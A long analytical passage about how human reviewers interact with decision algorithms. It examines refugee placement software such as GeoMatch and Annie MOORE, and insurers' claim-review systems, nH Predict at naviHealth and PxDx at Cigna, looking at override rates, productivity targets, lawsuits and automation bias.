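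Rigid procedures also do not always remove the opportunity for favouritism. When only Telangana's Collectors could correct the register, discretion moved to an office that was harder to reach and still depended on reports from local staff. Evidence that bribery fell after Dharani was introduced would considerably change the assessment of the portal, but complaints about its errors cannot show whether bribery fell.

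A limited override, with written reasons that an auditor can check, would keep most of the consistency that the Australian department wants. But it would also make assessors answerable for the wrong results they let through, including those they had no time to examine. Assessors who are not allowed to alter a result can fully defend themselves against blame for the formula.

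## How algorithms place refugees and what placement staff can change

Officers who decide where in a country refugees will live have more freedom than Australian aged-care assessors, who may not change the results that software produces from their assessments. Placement software recommends a location for each family, and the officer can choose another. The two best-known tools are GeoMatch and Annie MOORE. Stanford University's Immigration Policy Lab developed GeoMatch, which the Swiss government has tested. HIAS, a non-profit agency that resettles refugees in the United States, adopted Annie MOORE. Officers' freedom is still limited, because they often know little about the family and a slot they give to one family is no longer available to another.

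### From a family's file to a recommended place

Where refugees first live affects whether they find work, and the best place differs from person to person. Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues found in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (2018) that in Switzerland, speaking French helps refugees more in a French-speaking canton, or region, than in a German-speaking one. Yet Swiss officials distributed asylum seekers at random, in proportion to each canton's population, and American agencies mostly sent families to whichever local office had room.

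GeoMatch uses records of earlier arrivals to estimate each refugee's chance of employment in every possible place. It then combines the estimates for each family, because officials place families together. Finally, it selects the placements with the highest total, within the limits on how many families each place can take.

Combining the estimates involves a policy choice. Suppose two adults have chances of 0.30 and 0.40 of finding work in a town. The preferred measure in the 2018 paper was the chance that at least one of them would find work, which is 0.58 if the two chances are independent. The later Swiss version of GeoMatch averaged the adults' chances at the government's request, which would give 0.35. Annie adds them to get the expected number of workers, 0.70. Families with several working-age adults carry more weight in a sum than in an average, so the choice of formula can change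 which family is sent to a town.

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the Swiss version of GeoMatch. It used a refugee's gender, age, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language to predict the share of months they would work over three years. The government's register did not record education, occupation, work history or command of the local language, so a nurse and a farm labourer of the same age and background could receive the same prediction. GeoMatch also had to meet quotas for distributing asylum seekers across the 26 cantons, with separate quotas for several nationalities.

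Annie predicts whether a refugee will have a job 90 days after arrival. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) reports that this was the only outcome American agencies recorded systematically. HIAS placed refugees through about 20 local partners, called affiliates, but only seven had received enough people to have their own estimates. The rest shared a single estimate, so an officer who knew that a particular small town had good jobs had information the model lacked. Annie can also account for housing, English classes, school places, and whether an affiliate can support a family's language or a single parent.

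HIAS staff review the result on a screen that shows each family as a tile inside its recommended affiliate. They can drag a family elsewhere and watch its score and the total expected employment change (Ahani and Trapp, 2021, *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools*). The tile turns red if the new affiliate lacks a service the family needs. Staff can still lock the family in there, perhaps because they know that people there speak a similar enough language, and rerun the software for everyone else. Swiss officers, by contrast, saw one recommended canton and accepted or overrode it.

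### The assignment problem

Both tools solve a version of what mathematicians call the assignment problem. Let $p_{ij}$ be family $i$'s estimated chance of employment in place $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if the family goes there and 0 if it does not. The software chooses the placements that

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i \sum_j p_{ij}x_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_j x_{ij}=1 \text{ for every family } i, \quad \sum_i x_{ij}\leq c_j \text{ for every place } j.$$

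The first condition assigns each family to exactly one place. The second keeps each place within its capacity, $c_j$. Real systems add further conditions and may count people instead of families, so that a large family uses more capacity.

Suppose two places have one slot each, and two families have these chances of employment:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Family A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Family B | 0.55 | 0.20 |

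Sending A to place 1 and B to place 2 gives a total of 0.80. The reverse gives 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05, so the software sends A to place 2.

An officer would struggle to justify this to family A. Place 1 is A's best option, and A has a better chance there than family B, which got the slot. B got it because B would do badly in place 2, but the officer cannot explain that without disclosing something about another family. Telling A what could have changed the result would not help much either. A would have needed a chance above 0.85 in place 1 or below 0.25 in place 2. A lower chance in place 2 would have helped because A lost place 1 partly for being likely to do reasonably well elsewhere.

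If the officer moves A to place 1 anyway, B has to take the slot in place 2, so A gains 0.10 and B loses 0.35. In a larger network, B might instead take a third family's slot, and that family would need another place. The officer hears A's objection, but B may never learn that it lost anything. An override that seems kind to the family that objects can therefore do greater harm to a family the officer never hears from.

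Sometimes two arrangements have nearly the same total score. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (2023) gives an example in which one refugee scores 0.70 and 0.40 in two places and another scores 0.68 and 0.39. Swapping them changes the total by only 0.01 but changes each person's own chance by about 0.30. An officer who knows something relevant about either person could reasonably ignore the recommendation.

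The example also assumes that both families arrive together. In practice, officers place families without knowing who will arrive next month. If they always choose the best available place for the current arrivals, the most desirable affiliates fill up early in the year, partly with families who would have done almost as well elsewhere. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that weighs a family's immediate prospects against the value of saving the slot for a later arrival. On HIAS data from 2014 to 2019, the method achieved over 98% of the employment possible with perfect knowledge of the year's arrivals, compared with about 90% for the older approach. Both figures assume the model's predictions are correct, so they measure how well the method uses those predictions, not how many refugees found jobs.

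The Swiss version of GeoMatch also simulated future arrivals and recommended the canton that would least disrupt their expected placements. This makes refusals even harder to explain. An officer may have to tell a family that it cannot have a vacant slot because another family, not yet in the records, will probably need it more.

### Predicted gains and a field trial

The first estimates of the tools' benefits came from backtests, which apply a method to past data. Researchers trained a model on earlier arrivals, used it to reassign a later group, and compared the group's predicted employment with its actual employment under the original placements. In the 2018 study, Bansak and colleagues estimated that GeoMatch would have raised the 90-day employment rate from 34% to 48% among refugees at a large American agency. In Switzerland, they estimated that it would have raised the third-year rate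 from 15% to 26%.

For HIAS's 2017 arrivals, the original Annie study estimated a gain of 22% to 38%, depending on which constraints staff activated. When the researchers required an average of at least three people per family at every affiliate, the gain fell to between 7% and 12%, and the software left nearly 80 of the 329 families unplaced. Without the service constraints, the software sent about a quarter of refugees to affiliates that lacked support they needed. When staff placed people by hand, they had done the same for about 12% of families, and the missing support was mostly for language.

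Nobody can observe how reassigned families would have fared in their new places, so a backtest must rely on the model's predictions. This creates a risk called the winner's curse. If software picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, it tends to pick ones that are too high, and a researcher who uses the same estimates to measure the gain will count the errors as improvements. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) uses refugee matching as a case study. The original Annie study tested for uncertainty by drawing new employment chances from the estimated distribution, and found that the expected result changed by less than 2% in almost every scenario. But the new values came from the same model, so this check might miss a consistent error in the model.

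The Swiss trial provides stronger evidence because it measured actual employment. Between January 2020 and June 2023, about half of 2,000 cases, each a family or a single refugee, received a GeoMatch recommendation. For the rest, a computer drew the recommended canton at random under the same quotas. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method produced the recommendation.

Adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months over three years. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33, so the true effect could be very small. After 36 months, at least one adult had a job in 47.7% of the comparison cases, and GeoMatch raised that share by 5.2 points. For individual refugees, the gain at that point was 4.6 points, less than half the 11 points that the Swiss backtest had predicted. However, the backtest's task was easier because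 it ignored the nationality quotas and placed a whole year's arrivals at once.

The researchers found no detectable effect for people placed in 2020 or 2021, but a gain of 3.9 points in months worked for those placed in 2022 and 2023. They attribute the difference to the pandemic, which made older employment data a poor guide. This explanation is plausible, but they did not plan the comparison in advance. GeoMatch's developers ran the trial themselves, so independent replication would make its results more convincing.

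Governments and agencies have piloted placement algorithms in Switzerland, the Netherlands, the United States and Canada. HIAS began using one of these, Annie, in May 2018. President Trump suspended the US refugee admissions programme in January 2025, which cut off most of the arrivals Annie was designed to place.

### When officers override the recommendation

Swiss officers overrode about 3% of recommendations. In their written explanations, they often cited family ties, family reunification rules or medical needs that required a particular canton. An employment model can easily miss these facts, and the officers had the authority to act on them.

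The low override rate is weak evidence of the recommendations' quality. Officers followed 96.5% of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also followed GeoMatch slightly more often in 2020 and 2021, when it had no detectable effect on employment, than in the two later years, when it did.

This does not prove that the officers were rubber-stamping. A random canton was close to what the normal procedure would have produced, so accepting one was not a mistake. Officers worked from the asylum register without meeting the applicants, and had no obvious way to tell which canton offered better job prospects. They had also removed cases in which the law required a particular canton before entering the rest into the tool. The trial data omit those earlier decisions, so the 3% understates how much human judgement went into placement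 overall. Drawing general conclusions about overrides requires cases in which reviewers could have recognised a bad recommendation.

Ahani and Trapp describe HIAS's controls in detail but do not report how often staff used them. Unlike Swiss officers, HIAS officers could see how much a move would lower a family's predicted employment score. But the score may leave out good reasons for moving a family. Bansak and Paulson (2020), in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, found that the look-ahead rule in the Swiss pilot could send uneven numbers of people to a place over time, which creates workload problems for resettlement staff. Placement officers at an American agency often tried to balance workloads informally, according to *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (2024). A family moved away from an overloaded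 office may have a lower score but get more help from a case manager.

### Who would answer for a bad placement

The Swiss trial measured employment, not complaints or disciplinary action, so it cannot show who was blamed when a placement went badly. It does show how hard it would be to identify a bad placement from one family's experience. Even with GeoMatch recommendations, nearly half of cases had no employed adult after three years. A family without work might not have found it in any other canton either.

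Whether a family could fairly blame the placement officer would depend on what the officer knew and could change. A Swiss officer who accepted a canton with poor job prospects had the authority to reject it but no information to justify doing so. Most responsibility for the employment result would lie with the officials who chose the data, the target outcome and the quotas. But the officer would deserve blame for ignoring a medical need in the file, because the officer could have noticed it and acted on it.

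HIAS officers had more information and more control, so they would bear more responsibility. An officer who locked a family into an affiliate without a suitable interpreter, despite the red warning, would need a good reason. Accepting the software's suggestion would be easier to defend, even when the officer's local knowledge favored another affiliate. If managers examined only the overrides that went wrong, officers would learn to accept recommendations they doubted. Managers would also have to examine the accepted recommendations that went wrong, and what happened to families who lost their places to others through successful overrides.

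The case manager at the local affiliate may be more exposed to a family's anger than the placement officer. American placement officers assign families to towns before the families arrive, without interviewing them. The case manager then helps the family find work, enrol the children in school and learn to use public transport. The US government assesses agencies each year on how many refugees have jobs within 90 days. If the software places a family in an unsuitable town, the case manager still has to help them find work there, despite not having chosen the town. Blaming the case manager for the family's unemployment would fit the pattern of a moral crumple zone, unless the case manager had also neglected the family.

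### Registration and refugee status

Mistakes at registration can affect placement before an officer sees a recommendation. The Swiss tool took nationality, native language and marital status from the government's register, which officers also relied on. If a clerk recorded the wrong language, the software could recommend an unsuitable canton and the officer might see nothing wrong. A missing family tie could make a family look free to go anywhere. The clerk or interpreter who recorded the details would have the best chance of catching such an error, provided staff could still correct the record afterwards.

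Refugee status determination, the process of deciding whether someone qualifies as a refugee, has higher stakes than placement. A wrongful refusal can deny a family legal protection and the chance of resettlement, which is more serious than the job it might lose through a poor placement. The reasoning behind placement software also does not apply to status decisions. Because each place has limited slots, an officer can defend a worse placement for one family by pointing to a larger gain for another. But recognising one family as refugees does not use up another's right to recognition, so a better overall result would not justify refusing a family that qualifies.

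The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, confirmed in September 2025 that it used algorithms to assist with status determination, according to African Arguments' *The Machine Cannot Hold*. The essay describes a system that analyses each case's procedural record to find delays caused by scheduling conflicts, too few interviewers or transport problems. Software that finds scheduling problems is much less risky than software that judges whether an applicant's account is true. UNHCR presents its tools as supporting protection officers, not replacing them.

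The essay's main objection is that UNHCR's 23-page document leaves out peer navigators, people from refugee communities who help others use services. Its author worked with navigators in Kampala. A study there found that even young refugees with good digital health skills often did not know about sexual health services or have access to them. Navigators knew which clinic's staff would not ask unwelcome questions and who needed someone to walk with them to the door. The author fears that managers will cut these workers once software appears to handle the processing.

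This evidence comes from health services, so it supports the argument about asylum claims only by analogy, and the budget cuts are a prediction. But applicants may well need similar help to understand a notice or explain clearly what happened to them. The essay also cites research in which unpaid refugee helpers had significantly worse depression over time than paid ones. If automation left applicants with more to work out for themselves, some of that work would probably fall to unpaid helpers, who have no authority to correct a file and no formal part in the decision.

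## How targets and time limits shape the review of insurance claims

Claims reviewers at American health insurers have more power than refugee placement officers. They are nurses, therapists and doctors who can usually read the patient's records, and many states require a doctor to make any final decision to refuse payment on medical grounds. But the insurer decides how many cases a reviewer must finish and, in some companies, how closely the results should match a forecast. A doctor who has the authority to reject the software's result has little discretion in practice without enough time to check it.

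Journalists have documented two such systems in detail. UnitedHealth Group's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, and Cigna's PxDx checks whether a test or treatment fits the diagnosis. Much of the evidence comes from leaked documents and former employees, who may be unhappier than those who stayed. Both companies dispute important parts of this evidence.

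### From a patient's file to a discharge date

NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, manages nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. Its clients sell Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated naviHealth in a series for the health-news site STAT.

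A naviHealth case manager, typically a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses, then uses drop-down menus to record details such as how well the patient can eat with a spoon or how much help he needs to reach the toilet. The software compares these details with a database of six million earlier patients and estimates the length of stay and discharge date. It estimated 17 days for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes.

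That number reflects how long similar patients stayed, which can differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people also leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. If insurers cut earlier stays short, those stays lower the estimates for later patients.

The case manager tells the family the date and reviews the patient's progress as the date approaches. She can ask for more time or recommend that payment stop, but only a naviHealth doctor can issue a denial. The patient can appeal to an outside contractor, though winning may gain only a few days. One former case manager said her supervisor had told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. NaviHealth replied that a second denial can have good reasons, for example that the patient's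 home now has the wheelchair ramp it lacked before.

The company says that doctors take part in coverage decisions and that it uses the tool to guide care, not to decide coverage. But the tool's estimate was among a doctor's reasons in the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The software estimated that she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days, and her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate while asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. According to the medical notes, she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision speculative at best.

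### A margin of 1%

In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023, it cut the margin to less than 1%. The company measured this across all of a case manager's patients, so ten patients with estimates totalling 100 days could stay no more than 101 days between them.

One case manager had 27 patients. If each had an estimated stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days. A 3% margin would allow almost 14 extra days across all her patients, but a 1% margin would allow fewer than five. One patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would exceed the smaller margin unless another patient left early. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon went back to hospital, so a stay that ended because the patient got worse may have improved the case manager's figures.

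Even if the estimates were right on average, many careful case managers would miss the target by chance. If stays typically differed from their estimates by eight days in either direction, the average for 27 patients would typically be off by about a day and a half, or 9% of the estimate. Nearly half of all case managers would then exceed a 1% margin by chance alone. Such differences mostly cancel out over many thousands of patients, so the target makes much more sense for a whole company than for one employee.

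A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures that supervisors never apply to an individual patient's care. But Ross and Herman found the target in a document that set out a single case manager's goals, and Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and former case manager, said her supervisor held her to it personally.

Lynch said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She attributed the late filing to her caseload. Because the company had more than one reason, her dismissal does not prove that missing the target alone could get someone fired. Other former employees described that risk, and said managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly asked for longer stays needed retraining. Appeals also counted against staff. They typically added several days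 to a stay, and Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that her patients were appealing too often.

UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not encourage employees to use a tool to deny care. It said that medical directors make every adverse decision under Medicare's criteria, and that it judges staff on many aspects of their work. But it did not address what happens before a case reaches the doctor. A case manager worried about her performance figures may not ask for an extension, leaving the doctor with no request to approve.

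In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that naviHealth's doctors were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor was not necessarily reading everything the staff wrote. NaviHealth said that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its doctors to read the whole file.

There are good reasons to watch the length of stays. Nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients more days than necessary, and a former care coordinator supported the algorithm because most patients want to go home, where infections are less likely. Several former employees found it useful for understanding what a patient would need, but objected to managers turning an estimate into a deadline. To discourage stays that are too short as well as too long, managers could also count returns to hospital and denials overturned on appeal,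 both of which may be signs of a premature discharge.

### Signing denials in batches

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks claims against a list and makes no forecast. Cigna staff drew up the list, which shows the illnesses for which the company would pay for each test or treatment. When a claim arrives after treatment, a computer compares its procedure code with its diagnosis code. If the two do not match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, with a denial ready for signature. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes the process. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

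According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The total time was therefore about

$$300{,}000 \times 1.2\ \text{seconds} = 360{,}000\ \text{seconds} = 100\ \text{hours}.$$

Cigna allotted four minutes to each decision of another kind, whether to approve expensive treatment in advance. At that pace, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of about 60 full-time doctors over the two months. Three doctors signed most of the denials. One signed 121,000, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed and more than 8,000 hours at four minutes each.

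The doctors were rubber-stamping, but automation bias explains little of their behavior. Former employees said PxDx gave them no patient records to compare with the result.

Cigna's own estimates suggest why. In 2014, managers considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that Cigna was paying for every time without looking at the file. They estimated that this would add 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that a conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examine the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. A proper review would have cost more than it saved, so for this test Cigna could realistically only pay or deny without review. It added the test, although the managers' presentation acknowledged that patients would have a bad experience and might pay more themselves.

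Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team developed PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and pointed out that patients could appeal. Cigna expected only 5% to do so.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the few who appealed. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. The second doctor had considered his individual case and still made a poor decision, so requiring someone to open the file would not have been enough on its own.

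Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because the review takes place after treatment, no patient goes without care. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain how the doctors examined them.

### A doctor who took too long

Other Cigna doctors did open files, but under time limits. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, describe Debby Day, who reviewed claims there for more than 15 years. Nurses could approve payment but had to send proposed denials to a doctor. Day said the nurses' files contained more and more errors after Cigna moved much of the work to the Philippines. In one file, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary. Day found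 that the patient's injury was to the hip and that the scan was needed.

Such checks took time, and each month Cigna sent more than 70 doctors a spreadsheet comparing their output. Cigna would not disclose how it calculated the scores. Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula that exactly reproduced 87% of them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_k n_k t_k}{H}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of cases of type $k$ that a doctor finished, $t_k$ is the time Cigna allotted to each one, and $H$ is the hours the doctor worked. If every case is a request for advance approval, allotted four minutes, a doctor must finish 120 cases in an eight-hour day to score 100%.

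In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, slightly below the median, and warned that it could fire her if she fell short. If every case in a day was rated at four minutes, she would have had to finish 84, which allowed nearly six minutes for each. But if ten of them took half an hour each, she would have had about two and a half minutes for each of the other 74. Catching an error does not raise the score. Day and her colleagues asked how often their decisions were overturned on appeal, and she said nobody would tell them.

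Day said that the limits favoured denial, because a doctor could paste in the reasons the nurse had already written. Another former Cigna doctor agreed. Cigna argued that approving everything would be quicker, since a denial requires a closer look at the records, a letter and sometimes a telephone call. Both accounts could be true of different doctors, because a careful denial probably takes longer than an approval, but a careless one may be the fastest option when the nurse has recommended it. Cigna could settle the matter by publishing how long its doctors spent on approvals and denials of similar requests.

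The company also said it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, and that neither denials nor handling times affected doctors' pay. Yet Day's manager wrote in 2019 that case volume was one factor in pay rises, bonuses and stock awards. Volume and handling time are different measures, but a doctor with fixed working hours can handle more cases only by spending less time on each.

Quick decisions are valuable to patients waiting for treatment. Day did not oppose denials, and earlier in her career she had written a policy against unnecessary use of an expensive immune therapy that she said saved Cigna millions of dollars and earned her bonuses.

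### How many denials are wrong

The best recent figures on denials come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general on requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the study cover 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. The insurers refused 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. NaviHealth handled half of all requests and refused 14%. The insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that patients appealed.

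Out of 1,000 requests, insurers refused 120. Patients appealed about 22 of those refusals, and the insurers reversed about 21, or 95% of the refusals appealed. Nobody challenged the other 98, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 98 were correct, to about 99%, if all 98 were mistaken. The appealed cases may not be typical, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while the frailest patients may be least able to.

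A hospital may send records on appeal that it left out of the original request, so a reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. Still, insurers reversed some other denials less often than those for nursing facilities. In a companion study, they overturned 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for rehabilitation hospitals, according to the hospital association AHA. The first review of nursing-facility requests seems to have gone wrong unusually often, and the inspector general asked regulators to find out why. To measure the error rate, independent clinicians would have to examine a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

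These figures also do not show what nH Predict did. They concern admission to a nursing facility, whereas the main dispute about nH Predict is over when payment should end for patients already there. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had also used the algorithm to screen admission requests, but the current employee said this stopped in the summer of 2023, about a year before the month the inspector general studied. NaviHealth may also have received different kinds of cases than other reviewers did.

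A restriction on what frontline reviewers could approve may be more relevant. Until November 2023, naviHealth did not let them approve rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes. They had to pass these requests to doctors, who usually refused them, according to the same two employees. NaviHealth disputed this and said it had sent the cases to doctors because the cases were complex. Seven months after naviHealth lifted the restriction, insurers and their contractors still refused 40% of requests from nursing-home residents, compared with 11% of those from everyone else.

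### What the courts have been asked to decide

Families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict replaced doctors in deciding when payment should stop. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the case has no merit.

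The complaint alleges that about 90% of the algorithm's denials failed on appeal. Social media posts have presented this as a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains the figure in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, about two of every 1,000 denied patients appealed, and we can infer almost nothing from their results about how often the algorithm was wrong.

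The judge dismissed several claims but allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract. Its plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the case depends on whether they did.

That makes reviewers' working conditions relevant evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about post-acute care. She refused only the disciplinary records of naviHealth's other employees, though the National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) incorrectly states that she refused the request about staff incentives.

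Elkins also ordered the company to identify the members of its internal AI Review Board, the people who developed nH Predict and those who trained staff to use it. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code. The company objected that thousands of current and former employees had taken part in decisions to end payment, so she limited the request for their names to the cases of 300 patients. The National Law Review article suggests that policyholders could use similar requests in property and liability cases to find out whether software had replaced an adjuster's judgement.

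UnitedHealth had until 29 April to produce the documents, as Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. In August, the families were opposing UnitedHealth's late attempt to add another defence, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a separate class action with similar allegations and says that only physician medical directors issue denials.

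Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 over PxDx. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company's doctors automatically denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm". A procedure that checks codes against a list is a very simple algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

The judge accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx denials, as InsuranceNewsNet reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients have difficulty knowing which process led to their refusal, because a letter sent after a two-second review can carry a doctor's signature like any other. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which also mentions a second PxDx class action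 in Connecticut. On 30 October, the California plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports for the legal news service Law360. Certifying the class would allow the claims to be pursued together but would not establish that Cigna had broken the law.

### Blamed by patients, managers or both

NaviHealth's case managers were blamed by both patients' relatives and their own managers. Some relatives screamed at Lynch because payment was ending, and she told them that she was only a messenger. Her managers criticised her because stays were too long. She could argue for more time when she saw that a patient was unsafe, but a doctor made the decision, and she risked her job if she argued too often. When she was blamed for denials she had opposed, she was in a moral crumple zone. A case manager who kept quiet about a patient she knew was unsafe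 would deserve some blame, though less the more she stood to lose by speaking up.

Doctors had less contact with the families but were more directly involved in the formal decision. UnitedHealth and Humana defend themselves by saying that medical directors decide. This protects the companies against the charge that software replaced doctors, but it makes the doctors responsible for every bad denial. If the plaintiffs prove that the doctors merely accepted a date, the companies lose that defence and the doctors are partly excused. The doctors would still bear some blame, because a doctor with the file and the authority to read it should have noticed that a patient still needed intravenous treatment. The documents that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce could show whether the doctors also had targets that discouraged them from checking the file.

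It is harder to excuse the Cigna doctors who signed PxDx denials by saying they did not know. A doctor who signs tens of thousands of refusals in a month knows that she has not studied each patient, even if she does not know which refusals are wrong. ProPublica named three of these doctors and published how many denials each had signed, so those three did face public criticism. But Muney's team designed the process, managers chose which tests to add, and a former official said Cigna's lawyers approved the process. These people decided that no one would read the files. The published accounts do not reveal what would have happened to a doctor who refused to sign a batch.

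The defendants in these lawsuits are companies, so the staff whose names UnitedHealth must disclose are more likely to testify than to pay damages. But employers can also penalize staff. Day kept checking files while on her improvement plan and complained to human resources. An employee there replied that Day's supervisor had to hold everyone to the metrics. Cigna says it found no wrongdoing in how it treated her. Day became depressed, worked part time for several months and retired in 2022.

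## Whether human reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes

Cigna's doctors could not catch mistakes in files they never opened. Many other reviewers have the file and some time to read it, and laws that require human review generally assume that these reviewers will correct the software's mistakes. Reviewers can also replace right results with wrong ones, so counting only the mistakes they catch does not show whether they help.

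### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system answers yes or no in every case and is wrong in a share $e$ of them. Reviewers override a share $h$ of the wrong results and a share $f$ of the right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong result always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it. Errors therefore fall only when

$$he > f(1-e).$$

In 1,000 cases with $e$ at 10%, $h$ at 40% and $f$ at 10%, the system gets 100 wrong, and the reviewers fix 40 of them. It gets the other 900 right, but the reviewers wrongly override 90. Errors rise from 100 to 150, even though the reviewers are four times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one.

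That ratio was too low because right results outnumbered wrong ones by nine to one. The reviewers had to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong result as a right one to reduce errors overall. A ratio of two and a half would be enough if the system erred in 30% of cases, but the ratio would have to exceed 99 if it erred in 1%. The same staff can therefore reduce total errors when a system is often wrong but increase them when it is rarely wrong.

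The inequality also means that more than half of all overrides must be correct. In the example, only 40 of 130 were. An agency could check this by asking independent experts to re-examine only the cases its staff changed.

The formula counts every error equally, but an agency may consider some errors worse than others. If the 40 corrected errors were children left in danger and the 90 new ones were unnecessary home visits, many people would accept the exchange. Reviewing is also harder when there are more than two possible answers, because reviewers may replace one wrong answer with another.

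The relevant comparison is between a system with reviewers and the same system without them. Many field studies instead compare staff who see a computer's score with staff who do not. Staff who see the score may make better decisions than those who do not, but still do worse than the score alone because they override it badly.

### Accepting, rejecting and choosing advice

Automation bias reduces the share of wrong results that reviewers override. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A child-protection worker makes an error of omission if she ignores a worrying telephone call because the software gave no warning. She makes an error of commission if she orders an investigation because of a high score, despite good evidence that the child is safe.

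Some of the best-known studies of automation bias concern pilots who relied on automated cues when they should have looked for information themselves. In its review of this research, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely on software too much, while having to answer to others makes them more careful. In Spatola's experiments on tools that give people direct answers, participants came to rely on the tools more over time (*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, 2026). When the tools later gave wrong guidance, participants were less able to detect even obvious errors. An agency that judged such a tool by its first few months could miss this.

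People can also trust software too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the system is more accurate than a person. It may lead reviewers to override more results, both wrong and right. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as identifying a fault in a machine, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Studies of aversion have mostly used forecasts, such as whether a defendant will return to court. A reviewer who doubts a forecast has little to check it against, because the outcome is not yet known.

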